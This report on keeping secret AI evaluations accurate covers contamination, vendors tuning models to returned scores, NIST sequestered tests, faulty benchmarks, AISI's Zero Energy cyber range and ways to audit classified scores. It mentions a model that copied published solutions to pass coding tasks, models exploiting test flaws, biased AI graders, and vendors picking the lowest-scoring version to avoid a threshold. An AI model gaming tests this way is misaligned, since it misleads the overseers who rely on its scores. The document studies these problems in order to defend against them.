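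A more expensive approach is to write a new test. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems that annotators at Scale AI wrote in the style of GSM8k. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the difficulty was similar. Some models did up to 8 percent worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time lost very little. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the leading models were trained on GSM8k too but could solve such problems anyway. They point out that Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and that the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone.

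These models are now old, and grade-school arithmetic no longer challenges leading models. The results still suggest that accidental contamination tends to add a few points to a score rather than make a weak model look strong, though a few points can decide the outcome when a score is near a threshold.

### What classification closes and what it leaves open

Test items most commonly get into training data by being posted online, which classification prohibits. Running the test on a closed network or in a suitably approved enclave also keeps the items out of the vendor's logs. But classification does not remove material that was already on the web when the agency wrote its test, so a model may have trained on it.

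A model may have trained on solutions to test items that the evaluator adapted from public sources. An agency in a hurry may take a puzzle from an old hacking competition and change the names and addresses, but the solutions that competitors posted afterwards are still online and in training data. The small models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained failed when the numbers changed, but a capable model that has trained on a solution may be able to apply the method to the altered puzzle. The score is then too high if the agency wants to know whether the model can find weaknesses that nobody has described. Knowledge of published techniques still belongs in the score when the agency is testing whether the model can break into networks with known weaknesses, because that knowledge is part of the danger.

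Test content can also reach the training data through contractors. Vendors pay specialists to write difficult problems with worked solutions for training, and the same specialists are obvious candidates to write an agency's test. An expert on industrial control systems, for example, might work for both a vendor and an agency. Her nondisclosure agreement would forbid her to reuse the agency's test items, but she would probably still write similar problems for the vendor. This kind of leak is plausible but undocumented. An agency could reduce the risk by asking its test writers what else they write and for whom.

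A vendor can also improve on a secret test by training on public tasks of the same kind. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on which of two anonymous models better answered their prompt. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test of similar prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Several members of the team work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, but the experiment doesn't depend on their complaints about how the site treats vendors. Training on public hacking exercises could similarly raise a model's score on an NSA test. Some of the gain might be real skill, which the agency would want to measure, and some might be familiarity with the format.

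The evaluator itself opens the last route when it tells vendors their scores.

### What a vendor can learn from its scores

Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena in a single month before releasing Llama 4. The site let some vendors test many versions and publish only the best result, which inflates scores even if nobody cheats. Suppose a vendor submits ten versions to a 200-item test, and each has a true score of 65 percent. If chance affects each version independently, the highest of the ten scores will be about 5 points too high on average.

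A vendor facing a threshold may want a low score. Under Executive Order 14409, a high score brings a model into the government's framework, so a vendor that wanted to stay out could submit ten versions and release the one that scored lowest. Picking the luckiest result distorts the measurement whether the vendor wants a high score or a low one.

A vendor that changes its model after every score can do more than pick a lucky version. It can keep each change that moved the score the right way, including changes that only happened to suit these 200 items. There is a mathematical limit on how far this can go. Take a test of n items drawn at random from all possible items of that kind, and call the score a model would get on all of them its true score. For one model, chosen without any knowledge of the items, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard result in probability theory) puts the chance that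 the measured score misses the true score by more than ε at no more than 2·exp(−2nε²). With M models, the chance that at least one of them misses by that much is at most M times as large. Setting 2M·exp(−2nε²) equal to a small probability d and solving for ε gives the largest gap to expect:

ε = √( ln(2M/d) / (2n) )

With probability at least 1 − d, none of the M models has a larger gap than this. The table gives the result for 200 items and d = 0.05.

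| What the vendor does | Models it could have submitted (M) | Largest gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Submits one model | 1 | 9.6 |
| Submits ten models, all fixed in advance | 10 | 12.2 |
| Submits ten in turn, each chosen after pass or fail answers | 1,023 | 16.3 |
| Submits ten in turn, each chosen after scores rounded to the nearest 10 points | about 2.6 billion | 25.2 |
| Submits ten in turn, each chosen after exact scores | about 5 × 10²⁰ | 35.9 |

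M includes every model that the vendor could have submitted if the answers had come out differently. If each answer is pass or fail, the first model is fixed, and depending on the earlier answers, the second is one of two, the third is one of four, and the tenth is one of 512, which makes 1,023 possible models in total. An exact score on 200 items can take 201 values, so the possibilities multiply by 201 with each answer. Blum and Hardt (2015) count possibilities the same way in a proof in *The Ladder*.

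These are worst-case bounds, and real errors will normally be much smaller. Even for a single model, the bound of 9.6 points is wider than the usual 95 percent margin of about 6.6 points for a score of 65 percent, because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold whatever the true score is. To reach a gap of 35.9 points, a vendor would need to find the most misleading model available, and it has no practical way to do that. Contestants in the machine learning competitions that Blum and Hardt studied could see the test questions, so they could probe for the answers one submission at a time, but a vendor in a classified test sees neither the questions nor the answers. Still, an evaluator that has returned ten exact scores on 200 items can no longer use these bounds to rule out a serious error.

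The limit covers only what leaks through the scores, so it gives no protection if the test items themselves reach the training data. It also requires the items to be a random sample, but agencies are likely to pick many of theirs by hand.

An evaluator can narrow the gap by writing more items. With 2,000 items instead of 200, the worst-case gap after returning exact scores for ten models drops from 35.9 points to 13.4. But ten times as many secret tasks would cost far more to write and check, so returning less information is often more practical.

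### Ways to return less information

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions in which teams submit repeatedly. The organizer reports a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise the organizer repeats the previous best. With a margin of 5 points, a vendor whose models scored 60, 62, 58 and 67 percent would see 60, 60, 60 and 65. It would not learn that its second model did slightly better than the first or that its third did worse. Such small differences are mostly chance, and tuning a model to them would fit it to the particular test items.

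The method works because the reported score never falls and can rise only a limited number of times. With a 5-point margin, it can take at most 21 values. These limits rule out most of the branches. The worst-case error grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, while it can grow with the square root under the usual practice of reporting every score. Blum and Hardt also re-scored the submissions to a real contest on the competition website Kaggle. The Ladder's ranking was very close to the original, and the differences were not statistically significant, so contestants would have lost little useful information.

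For a small number of submissions, however, a plain pass or fail is safer. With ten submissions and a 5-point Ladder on 200 items, the formula gives a worst-case gap of 22.5 points, compared with 16.3 for pass or fail, and the Ladder's rounding can add to the error in the reported score. By the hundredth submission the Ladder has the smaller gap, at 37.7 points compared with 42.7, but by then neither result is of much use. The Ladder suits long-running tests with many items. In a test that vendors might want to fail, the evaluator would also have to reverse the Ladder so that it reports only significant falls.

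A vendor could get around the Ladder by entering under several names. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. An evaluator should therefore treat a vendor, its subsidiaries and any partner that shares its scores as a single participant.

The reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues (2015) describe in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, uses two sets of items of the same kind, one that the vendor may study and one that stays secret. The evaluator scores the model on both. If the scores are close, the evaluator returns the score on the open set, which the vendor already knew. If they are far apart, the evaluator returns the secret score with a small random error added. The evaluator also randomizes its threshold for "close"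 and limits how many times it will reveal a discrepancy. The randomness is large enough that swapping any one secret item for another would barely change the probability of each answer, a property called differential privacy.

Suppose a model scores 62 percent on the open items and 64 on the secret ones, and the tolerance is about 5 points. The evaluator reports the open score, 62. If the secret score were 48, the evaluator might report 47 or 49, and the vendor would learn that its model had learned the practice items and not the skill. That result helps the vendor and reveals very little about any single secret item. But the open items have to be a fair sample of the same kind of task as the secret ones, and publishing such a sample could reveal which skills the agency fears. In a classified evaluation, the "open" set might therefore have to go only to cleared vendor staff who need it.

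None of these methods gives a vendor enough detail to repair a fault.

### NIST's tests on sequestered data

NIST's face recognition tests are the closest long-running unclassified equivalent. A developer signs an agreement and sends NIST a finished program containing its trained model. NIST runs the program on its own computers, using government photographs that it withholds from developers, such as mugshots and visa pictures. According to *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), NIST provides no training images, and the software may not adapt to the test photographs or contact any server. Before the test, NIST and the developer each run the program on a few validation images and compare the outputs to confirm that NIST's copy behaves like the developer's.

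The developer gets back a report with error rates for each collection of photographs and for particular groups of people and types of image, as well as the program's speed and memory use. The report does not include the photographs themselves. NIST also publishes the results, and its *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021) rules out anonymous participation, so a developer that does badly cannot quietly withdraw its score, as some vendors could on Chatbot Arena.

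NIST gives developers detailed results but limits how often they can submit software. In 2019 the limit was one submission every four months, partly to slow any tuning of software to the test data. NIST's *Agreement to Participate in Friction Ridge Image and Features Technology Evaluation* (2025), for a test of fingerprint software, requires a wait of 120 days between submissions. NIST's large image collections also make such tuning less effective. If a test consisted of a million independent searches, returning ten exact scores would leave a worst-case gap of about 0.8 percentage points. A secret hacking test with 200 tasks is too small to have this protection, so its evaluator has more reason to hold back exact scores.

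NIST (2018) tested 127 face recognition programs from 39 developers on 26.6 million photographs that the developers had never had access to. Searches for another photograph of the same person failed 0.2 percent of the time, down from 4 percent in 2014 and 5 percent in 2010. About 25 developers had programs that beat the best one from 2014. Progress appears to have continued, by vendors' own accounts. IDEMIA claims over 40 percent fewer errors in identifying people from visa photographs than with its 2025 submission, according to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026).

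It is much less clear how much of this improvement NIST's tests caused. NIST has written that its regular evaluations "fostered improvements in the state of the art", but it also credits the big jump after 2014 to convolutional neural networks, which transformed image recognition everywhere. Nobody can separate the two effects without a comparable industry that NIST did not test. The record does show that developers can improve greatly on a test without seeing its items. NIST kept the photographs from them, so memorization is unlikely to explain the gains.

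The AI Technology Evaluation, which NIST announced in July 2026, extends this practice to general AI models. Under the road map from NIST (2026), anyone can offer NIST a suitable dataset and a task. NIST runs the models that vendors submit and publishes their scores by name, with a measure of uncertainty, so vendors can see how their models and others did on the same data. According to its *FAQs*, NIST will protect the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive but unclassified government information.

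NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three opening tests. One has 641 trials in which models read measurements from quantum dots, tiny structures that hold single electrons. Another has 10,000 trials on checking variations in human genomes, and the third has 3,000 on recognizing public safety emergencies in images. At the launch in July, NIST had results for only one example model, and the evaluation period began in August, so it's too early to say whether the program improves anything. NIST also warns that a model's results on these tasks may not carry over to new ones.

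An agency could copy most of this for a classified test. Vendors would hand over a model and get back error rates by category at fixed intervals. Publishing the results under each vendor's name would be the hardest part to copy, because the results may themselves be classified.

### Retiring items and spotting a stale test

Evaluators should plan to replace a secret test set, because it becomes less accurate with each answer they give a vendor. They can use the formula to set a limit on those answers. If an evaluator gives only pass or fail answers and can tolerate a worst-case gap of 20 points, a 200-item set lets it test 17 models from the same vendor, one after another, before it needs new items. With 1,000 items, it can keep the gap under 10 points for 23 models. To stay within the limit, the evaluator has to log every answer it gives, including informal remarks to a vendor's staff about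 how a test went.

New items are easiest to use if the evaluator writes them at the same time as the old ones. Zhang and colleagues held back a small number of finished GSM1k problems that had passed every quality check, in case the rest leaked when sent through vendors' interfaces. NIST (2021) added two sets of photographs to its face recognition tests, one from airport immigration lanes and one from kiosks for registered travelers. NIST normally runs each developer's two most recent programs on new data, so the same software has scores on both old and new photographs.

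A classified evaluator can make the same comparison to check its test set for contamination. If a model does much better on the used items than on the reserve, contamination is a likely cause. But with a small reserve, the evaluator will miss moderate contamination. Suppose a model scores 65 percent on 200 used items, and its true score on unseen ones is 57 percent, a gap about as large as the worst in GSM1k. With 100 reserve items, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so the evaluator could not tell an 8-point gap from chance. Even with about 500 reserve items, which would reduce the standard error to 4 points, the evaluator would miss the gap about half the time.

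A model might also score lower on the reserve because its questions are harder. To check this, Zhang and colleagues tested two models that had trained only on text older than GSM8k. Both did about equally well on the two sets, which suggested that harder questions did not cause the drops in newer models. An agency could keep an old open-weight model on its classified network for the same purpose. If that model also does worse on the reserve, the evaluator should consider whether the items are harder before suspecting the vendor.

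When the evaluator has no unused items in reserve, it can alter the used ones. For a hacking task, it might change the passwords, addresses and file names, or move the weakness to another machine. A large drop in the model's score after a change that should make no difference suggests memorization. The evaluator has to make these changes by hand or with a model on its own classified network. Xu and colleagues used a public chatbot to reword public items, but the evaluator cannot send secret items to one.

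A test set can also become outdated without a leak, when someone independently publishes the weakness or technique that a task depends on. The evaluation team should therefore regularly compare the tasks with newly published vulnerabilities and note the date of each match. If models trained after that date improve on the matching tasks but not on the others, the team should score the matching tasks separately or retire them.

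It is best to decide in advance when to retire the whole set, because an agency that has spent years on a test will be reluctant to give it up. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k in June 2025, or earlier if three open models of different origins reached 95 percent on it. An agency could use a similar rule to retire a set. It would have to decide separately whether to publish the set, since a task that is no longer useful for testing new models may still describe a weakness in a real network.

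## Checking a score that outsiders cannot reproduce

A test set that no model has seen can still produce a wrong score, because the test and the software that runs it can contain errors. Outsiders who repeat public tests find wrong answer keys, broken harnesses, graders that reject good answers or favor certain models, and prompts too poor to show what a model can do. There is no reason to expect classified evaluators to make fewer of these mistakes.

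### What outsiders have found in public benchmarks

In some benchmarks, most of a model's apparent failures are errors in the test or its grading. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun et al., 2026), physicists sorted 308 apparent errors from six benchmarks by cause. The question or its answer key was wrong in 194 cases, the grader had rejected a correct answer in 95, and the model had got the physics wrong in only 19. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent expression √6P/18. For most of the benchmarks, the physicists looked only at questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, so these proportions would not hold for all questions. Even without checking any questions the model had solved, they threw out 86 of the 202 physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by specialists.

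CritPt, another of the six benchmarks, resembles a classified test because outsiders cannot see its answer key. The testing company Artificial Analysis had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32 percent on 70 CritPt problems. Ansari and colleagues had experts work out their own answers to 56 of them and tested the model again with the questions unchanged. It scored 83 percent. Even if it had failed the other 14 problems, it would have scored 66 percent on the full set. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to how the two groups ran and graded the test. But they had given the model tools and used their own grader, and without the official key they could not tell how much of the gap came from the tools, the grader, or errors in the key.

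Error rates in published tests range from a few percent to about half. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-language model, cites estimates that at least 3.3 percent of labels are wrong on average in ten standard test sets, and that 6.49 percent of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, contain errors. Tests with more complicated answers can have much higher error rates. According to *SALUS* (2026), a manual check of two benchmarks for writing database queries found errors in 37.7 percent of one and 50.1 percent of the other. *SALUS* also reports 68 errors in a random sample of 200 items, and 47 of those errors had survived an official update. So publishing a test lets outsiders find its errors but doesn't ensure that anyone corrects them.

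Tasks can be faulty even after experts have reviewed them. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that people had reviewed by hand, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. According to the website Useful Machines, OpenAI had audited 138 problems that one of its models did not consistently solve and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent. By July, OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* traces the faults to the tasks' origin in real software projects, which left many of them too strict or too vague. An agency that builds hacking tasks from real intrusions should expect similar faults.

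Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. More than half of the repairs changed only the grading files, so the total does not mean that two-thirds of the tasks had given wrong results. Some faults had raised scores. One leading model copied published solutions from a website on 351 tasks that it passed, and it passed only 237 of them after the team blocked the site.

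A score of zero can also mislead, because an evaluator who looks only at scores will blame the model even when the test is at fault. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) describes an audit of 125 command-line tasks that every model had failed. In 14 the reference solution did not work, 8 ran into limits of the test machines, and models could pass another 4 only by exploiting a flaw. For 21 more, nobody had established that a solution existed.

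Grading errors do more harm in a test with a threshold than in a ranking. In *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026), an AI model reviewed the answers that the official graders of two image-question benchmarks had marked wrong. It accepted 21 to 48 percent of them, which raised scores by 3 to 11 points but hardly changed the order of the four models. Such an error would barely matter to people choosing the best model from a leaderboard, but if a government compares each score with a fixed number, a shift of a few points in every score can change how it treats several models. AI graders can also be biased. In a pilot study in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026), some changed their scores when told whose answers they were judging.

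The effect of prompting and tools varies from model to model. Dan and colleagues ran each of three open-weight models in three harnesses. Two models' scores varied by less than 2 points, but the third, Inkling, scored 84, 90 and 92 percent. An evaluator that tries only one harness cannot tell whether the model's score would change much in another.

### How wrong answer keys can change a verdict

Given these rates, an evaluator could easily have wrong keys for 8 percent of a new secret test, or 16 items on a test of 200. A model that gives the right answer 90 percent of the time gets no credit on those 16 items, because its right answers don't match the key and we assume its wrong ones don't either. Its expected score is 0.90 × 184 / 200, or about 83 percent. If the threshold is 85 percent, the government would therefore treat a model that belongs above it as an ordinary one. The loss grows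 with ability, from 4 points for a model that is right half the time to 8 points for a perfect model.

A second team could look for bad keys by solving 40 randomly chosen items without seeing the key. The chance that the sample misses all 16 items with bad keys is the number of ways to choose 40 items from the 184 good ones, divided by the number of ways to choose 40 from all 200. This is 2.4 percent, so the sample has about a 98 percent chance of including at least one bad key. To catch it, the team must also solve the item correctly and notice that its answer differs from the key.

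Even if all 40 sampled keys are correct, the team can rule out 13 or more bad keys in the full set with 95 percent confidence, but not 12, and 12 would be enough to lower the model's expected score to 84.6 percent. If the team finds three bad keys in the sample, the true share of bad keys could be anywhere from about 2 percent to nearly 20 percent. The team should then solve the remaining items, because an adjusted score would be little better than a guess.

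Checking the items that a strong model failed is a faster way to find bad keys. The model in the example would fail about 34 items, including all 16 with wrong keys. But checking only failures can't give an error rate for the whole test. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected set of questions about long documents, acknowledges this limit in its own corrections. Checking failures also misses every item that gives credit for bad work. Dan and colleagues found 34 tasks with tests that were too weak, including one that a program could pass with a storage function that stored nothing. An evaluator therefore needs a random sample to estimate the error rate and a check of the failures to repair the test.

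### The Zero Energy report

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps its tasks private but publishes its methods and results, which places its tests between open benchmarks and classified ones. On 1 December 2026 it also disclosed a mistake in its own set-up. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and the accompanying technical report describe a test of three OpenAI models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy.

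Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing and building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier AISI networks contained a weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy had none. Each model started on a computer with access to the network but no login details for the company's systems, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. It had to recover the stored, scrambled form of the password of the main administrator of the research department's computers.

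GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in the 11 it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. If AISI had stopped every run after a day, it would have recorded at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes as failures.

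AISI's mistake was to misconfigure a router, which let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer machines. According to the report, the task was also easier because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, and because no human or AI defenders responded to the attack. However, AISI expects that better tools, bigger budgets or human guidance could improve the models' results.

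These details help outsiders interpret the score. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, so the router error, if it was present in those runs too, did not make the network easy. But outsiders can't search the network for other mistakes. Because the network has no intended route, its builders also can't easily tell an ingenious attack from one that exploits an accident in the set-up. All 23 successes were on the same network. Repeated runs show that a model's success there wasn't luck, but they are weak evidence of how it would do on a different network.

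A second private test doesn't necessarily settle such doubts. The security company Irregular had also tested GPT-6 Astra, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". AISI also calls Zero Energy hardened, but the model beat it repeatedly. The two organizations may use the word differently, but a reader who cannot examine either set of targets cannot tell.

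An agency running classified evaluations could publish almost as much as AISI does if its test network were fictional. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* why the institute moved from adapted hacking puzzles to its own networks, and an agency could explain its methods in similar detail without revealing a task. If the network copied a real one, however, even a description of its router might be secret.

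### Substitutes for open repetition

When the evaluator can't publish this much, it has to look for errors in other ways. The table shows which errors each of five alternative methods can reveal.

| Fault | Second cleared team | Planted items | Commitment | Matched unclassified test | Sealed archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer keys | Yes, in the items it solves | They show how well reviewers spot them | No | Rarely | Yes, after opening |
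| Broken harness | Yes, if it builds its own | Yes, if they imitate the fault | No | Yes, if both tests share the harness | Yes, if the harness still runs |
| Biased or faulty grader | Yes, if it does not know which model it is grading | Yes, if they imitate the fault | No | Yes, if both tests share the grader | Yes, after opening |
| Poor prompting | Yes, given enough time | No | No | Yes, outsiders can try to do better | Only if the model still exists |
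| Tasks or threshold changed after the results | No | No | Yes, after opening | No | Only with a commitment |

### A second team and planted items

The second team should get the tasks but not the answer key, the original scores or the name of the model. It solves the tasks itself, runs the model in its own harness and regrades the stored answers. Dan and colleagues used a similar procedure for their repairs. An engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a program from the edited instructions alone, and the team kept the edit only if that program passed the hidden tests. This reveals gaps that the writer of the instructions is unlikely to notice, having taken the missing information for granted.

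Reviewing short tasks is practical. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the 200 tasks that Dan and colleagues' audits had flagged, or about two hours per task, though a hacking task that takes days would need far more time. An AI model on the classified network could do the initial review. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a tool that looks for inconsistencies among a task's instructions, reference answer, grader and test environment, with experts making the final judgment.

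Two teams that search independently can also estimate how many errors they have both missed. Suppose one finds 8 bad keys and the other finds 10, with 5 in common. The second team has caught 5 of the first team's 8. If it caught the same share of all bad keys, there are 10 × 8 / 5 = 16 in total. Together the teams have found 13, so about three remain. The estimate will be too low if both teams miss the same difficult errors, as colleagues with the same training may well do. This is one argument for using testers from outside the program, and it has also come up in weapons testing.

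Evaluators can test a scoring system by planting submissions whose correct result they already know. The simplest are a correct solution, which should pass, and an empty one, which should fail. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), the benchmark τ-bench, which tests how AI agents deal with users under a company's rules, counted empty responses as successes. A single empty submission could have exposed this. Dan and colleagues tried both kinds of submission on all 642 tasks in their revised set. The maintainers who audited Terminal-Bench in *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) treat too little time, memory or disk space as possible faults in the test, so the correct solution should run under the same limits as the model.

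An evaluator can also plant a task that has no solution. If a model passes it, the grader is faulty or the model has found a way to cheat. The evaluator can plant wrong answer keys to test the reviewers. If the second team catches 8 out of 10, its detection rate is probably around 80 percent, but with so few items the 95 percent interval runs from 44 to 97 percent. Planted items test only for the kinds of faults the evaluator thought to imitate, and a team that recognizes them may check them more carefully than usual.

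### Committing to the test in advance

An evaluator could be suspected of dropping awkward tasks, or moving the threshold, after seeing a model's score. A cryptographic commitment lets it show later that it did neither. The method uses a hash, the same kind of short fingerprint that identifies software in an enclave:

1. The evaluator puts the tasks, answer key, scoring rules and threshold into a file, *m*.
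2. It draws a long random number, *r*, and keeps it secret.
3. It joins the two and computes the hash of the result, *c* = Hash(*m* ‖ *r*), a construction that *IMMACULATE* (2026) gives in a paper on auditing AI services.
4. It publishes *c*, with the date, before the test.
5. Later it shows *m* and *r* to a reviewer, who computes the hash again and compares it with the published one.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines the two properties the method depends on. The commitment must be hiding, meaning that *c* reveals nothing about *m*. It must also be binding, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different files that fit the same *c*.

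The random number is needed to keep the threshold hidden. If the evaluator committed to a whole-number threshold without one, anyone could hash every whole number from 0 to 100 and see which matched. With a 256-bit random number, there are far too many combinations to try.

The evaluator can also commit to the tasks in a way that lets it reveal one at a time. It commits to each task separately, hashes the commitments in pairs, hashes those results in pairs, and continues until it has a single hash to publish. For a test of 200 tasks, it can then prove that a particular task was in the set by showing the task, its random number and eight other hashes. A cleared reviewer could therefore check a disputed task without seeing the other 199.

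A commitment doesn't prove that the tasks were good, since a wrong answer key can be hashed too. It also doesn't prove that the evaluator ran the tasks it committed to. An enclave like the one Trask and colleagues used could show which tasks were run if its software also hashed the test files as it loaded them. A dishonest evaluator could publish several commitments and open only the convenient one, so each test needs a single entry in a dated public register. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* proposes a blockchain for a similar scheme, but an official gazette would be enough. The published hash is evidence only if someone opens the commitment, which a cleared inspector can do without making the tasks public.

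### A matched unclassified test

Outsiders can repeat part of the work if the evaluator writes an unclassified counterpart to each secret task that requires the same skill, is about as hard, and runs in the same harness with the same grader. The evaluator tests every model on both sets and measures how well the scores agree. Other laboratories then repeat the unclassified half. If they find a bug in the harness, or raise a model's score from 60 to 75 percent with better prompting, the secret score is probably too low too. They cannot find errors in the secret set's answer key this way. The two sets may also match poorly on the tasks that most need secrecy, because the knowledge those tasks require can't appear in an unclassified version.

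It is hard to measure how well the two tests agree because there are so few models. Dan and colleagues report scores for 11 systems on their full set of tasks and on 51 especially hard tasks within it. The correlation between a system's score on those 51 tasks and its score on the other 591 is about 0.60, but with 11 systems the 95 percent interval runs from about zero to 0.88. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash did about equally well on the other 591 tasks, yet Astra solved 46 of the hard ones and Gemini 30. The team chose the hard tasks for their difficulty, so a carefully matched pair of tests should agree better, but an evaluator would need many models to show this. The table gives the 95 percent interval for a measured correlation of 0.90, using Fisher's approximation, artanh(*r*) ± 1.96/√(*n* − 3), where *r* is the correlation and *n* the number of models.

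| Models tested on both sets | 95 percent interval for the correlation |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| 40 | 0.82 to 0.95 |

The real uncertainty is greater, because models from the same vendor tend to have similar strengths, and 7 of the 11 systems come from Anthropic or OpenAI. An agency can add older and weaker models to reach 20 or 40, but the correlation may then be high only because both tests separate weak models from strong ones. The government needs the tests to agree about models near the threshold. Correlation also doesn't reveal a constant difference between the tests. If every model scored 20 points lower on the secret test, the correlation would still be perfect, so the evaluator should also report the average gap between the scores and how much it varies.

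Comparing results task by task makes better use of a small number of models. When Dan and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses, the choice of task explained about 32 percent of the variation in success and the choice of model less than 3 percent. With 200 matched pairs of tasks, even one model gives 200 comparisons, enough to show which pairs are badly matched. But these comparisons can't show whether the next model, which may have different strengths, will do equally well on both halves.

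### A sealed archive

An evaluator can also preserve the whole test for later inspection. The archive should hold the tasks, answer key, harness, grading records, every answer the model gave, and the random numbers that open the commitments. A body other than the evaluator should keep it. The 2009 classification order already requires the agency to set a date or event for declassification, but the agency could let cleared reviewers open the archive much sooner, for example when it retires the test set.

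Nobody can verify the score from the archive while it is sealed, and officials may act on a wrong score for years before anyone opens it. Until then, the archive's main value is that the evaluation team knows someone will eventually check its work.

Software can also stop working as it ages. Dan and colleagues had to patch some of their test machines because an installer relied on download sources for an operating system that was no longer supported. *Benchmarks as Software* warns that tasks using live online services can become easier or harder after an audit. The archive therefore needs its own copy of every program and service the test uses. It also needs the model's weights, which the vendor may refuse to leave with the government for ten years. Without the weights, reviewers could still find wrong answer keys and grading errors by checking the stored answers, but they couldn't test whether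 better prompting would have raised the score.

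## Appointing an independent tester: lessons from weapons testing

A second team or a sealed archive helps only if someone outside the evaluation team does the checking. An agency that appoints its own checker can pick a friendly one, limit what that person sees or abolish the post. The US armed forces have had all of these problems, because they have long tested weapons too secret for outsiders to examine.

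### The Mark 14 torpedo

The US Navy's standard submarine torpedo in the Second World War, the Mark 14, carried a secret exploder, the Mark 6, designed to sense a ship's magnetic field and set off the warhead under the keel, where an explosion does the most damage. The Naval Torpedo Station at Newport, Rhode Island, both designed and tested the torpedo and the exploder. In May 1926 the station fired two live torpedoes with a prototype exploder at an old submarine. One passed underneath without exploding, and the other sank the submarine. One success in two attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 1 to 99 percent. For the next 15 years, the Navy tested the exploder only with dummy warheads and instruments. It wrote a manual but locked it in a safe instead of printing it for submarine crews.

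After the United States entered the war in December 1941, crews reported torpedoes that missed, exploded early or hit without exploding. The torpedo had three faults, and each one made the next harder to detect. One was that it ran about 11 feet deeper than its setting. Newport had missed this partly because its test torpedoes carried lighter warheads, and partly because the instrument that recorded depth had the same error as the one that controlled it. In June 1942 submariners in Australia fired torpedoes through a fishing net and measured the height of the holes. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the torpedo, accepted the result about six weeks later.

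With the depth corrected, early explosions became more obvious, and in June 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered his submarines to disconnect the magnetic device. They then had to rely on the ordinary contact mechanism, which often failed when a torpedo hit squarely. In July 1943 the submarine *Tinosa* fired nine torpedoes at a stationary ship from an ideal position, and all nine hit without exploding. Repaired firing pins reached the fleet that autumn, about 21 months after the war began.

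Secrecy only partly explains the torpedo's failures. Each torpedo cost about $10,000, so the peacetime Navy did not want to blow many up in tests. The contact mechanism also failed, though it depended on no secret principle. But secrecy kept the exploder away from the crews who might have found its faults in peacetime, and the organization that designed the weapon also judged the crews' complaints.

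### How the law separates developers from testers

By the 1970s each US military service had its own testers for new weapons, but they answered to the same commanders who wanted the weapons. In 1983 Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in the Pentagon. The Senate voted for the post 91 to 5 after scandals that included rifles jamming in Vietnam and failed tests of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

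The manufacturer and the military office buying a weapon still run developmental tests, checking the weapon against its specifications and repairing what fails. An operational test comes later. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines it as a field test, under realistic combat conditions, of whether "typical military users" could use the weapon effectively. A weapon can meet its specifications and still be of little use in combat, as the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) explains in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*.

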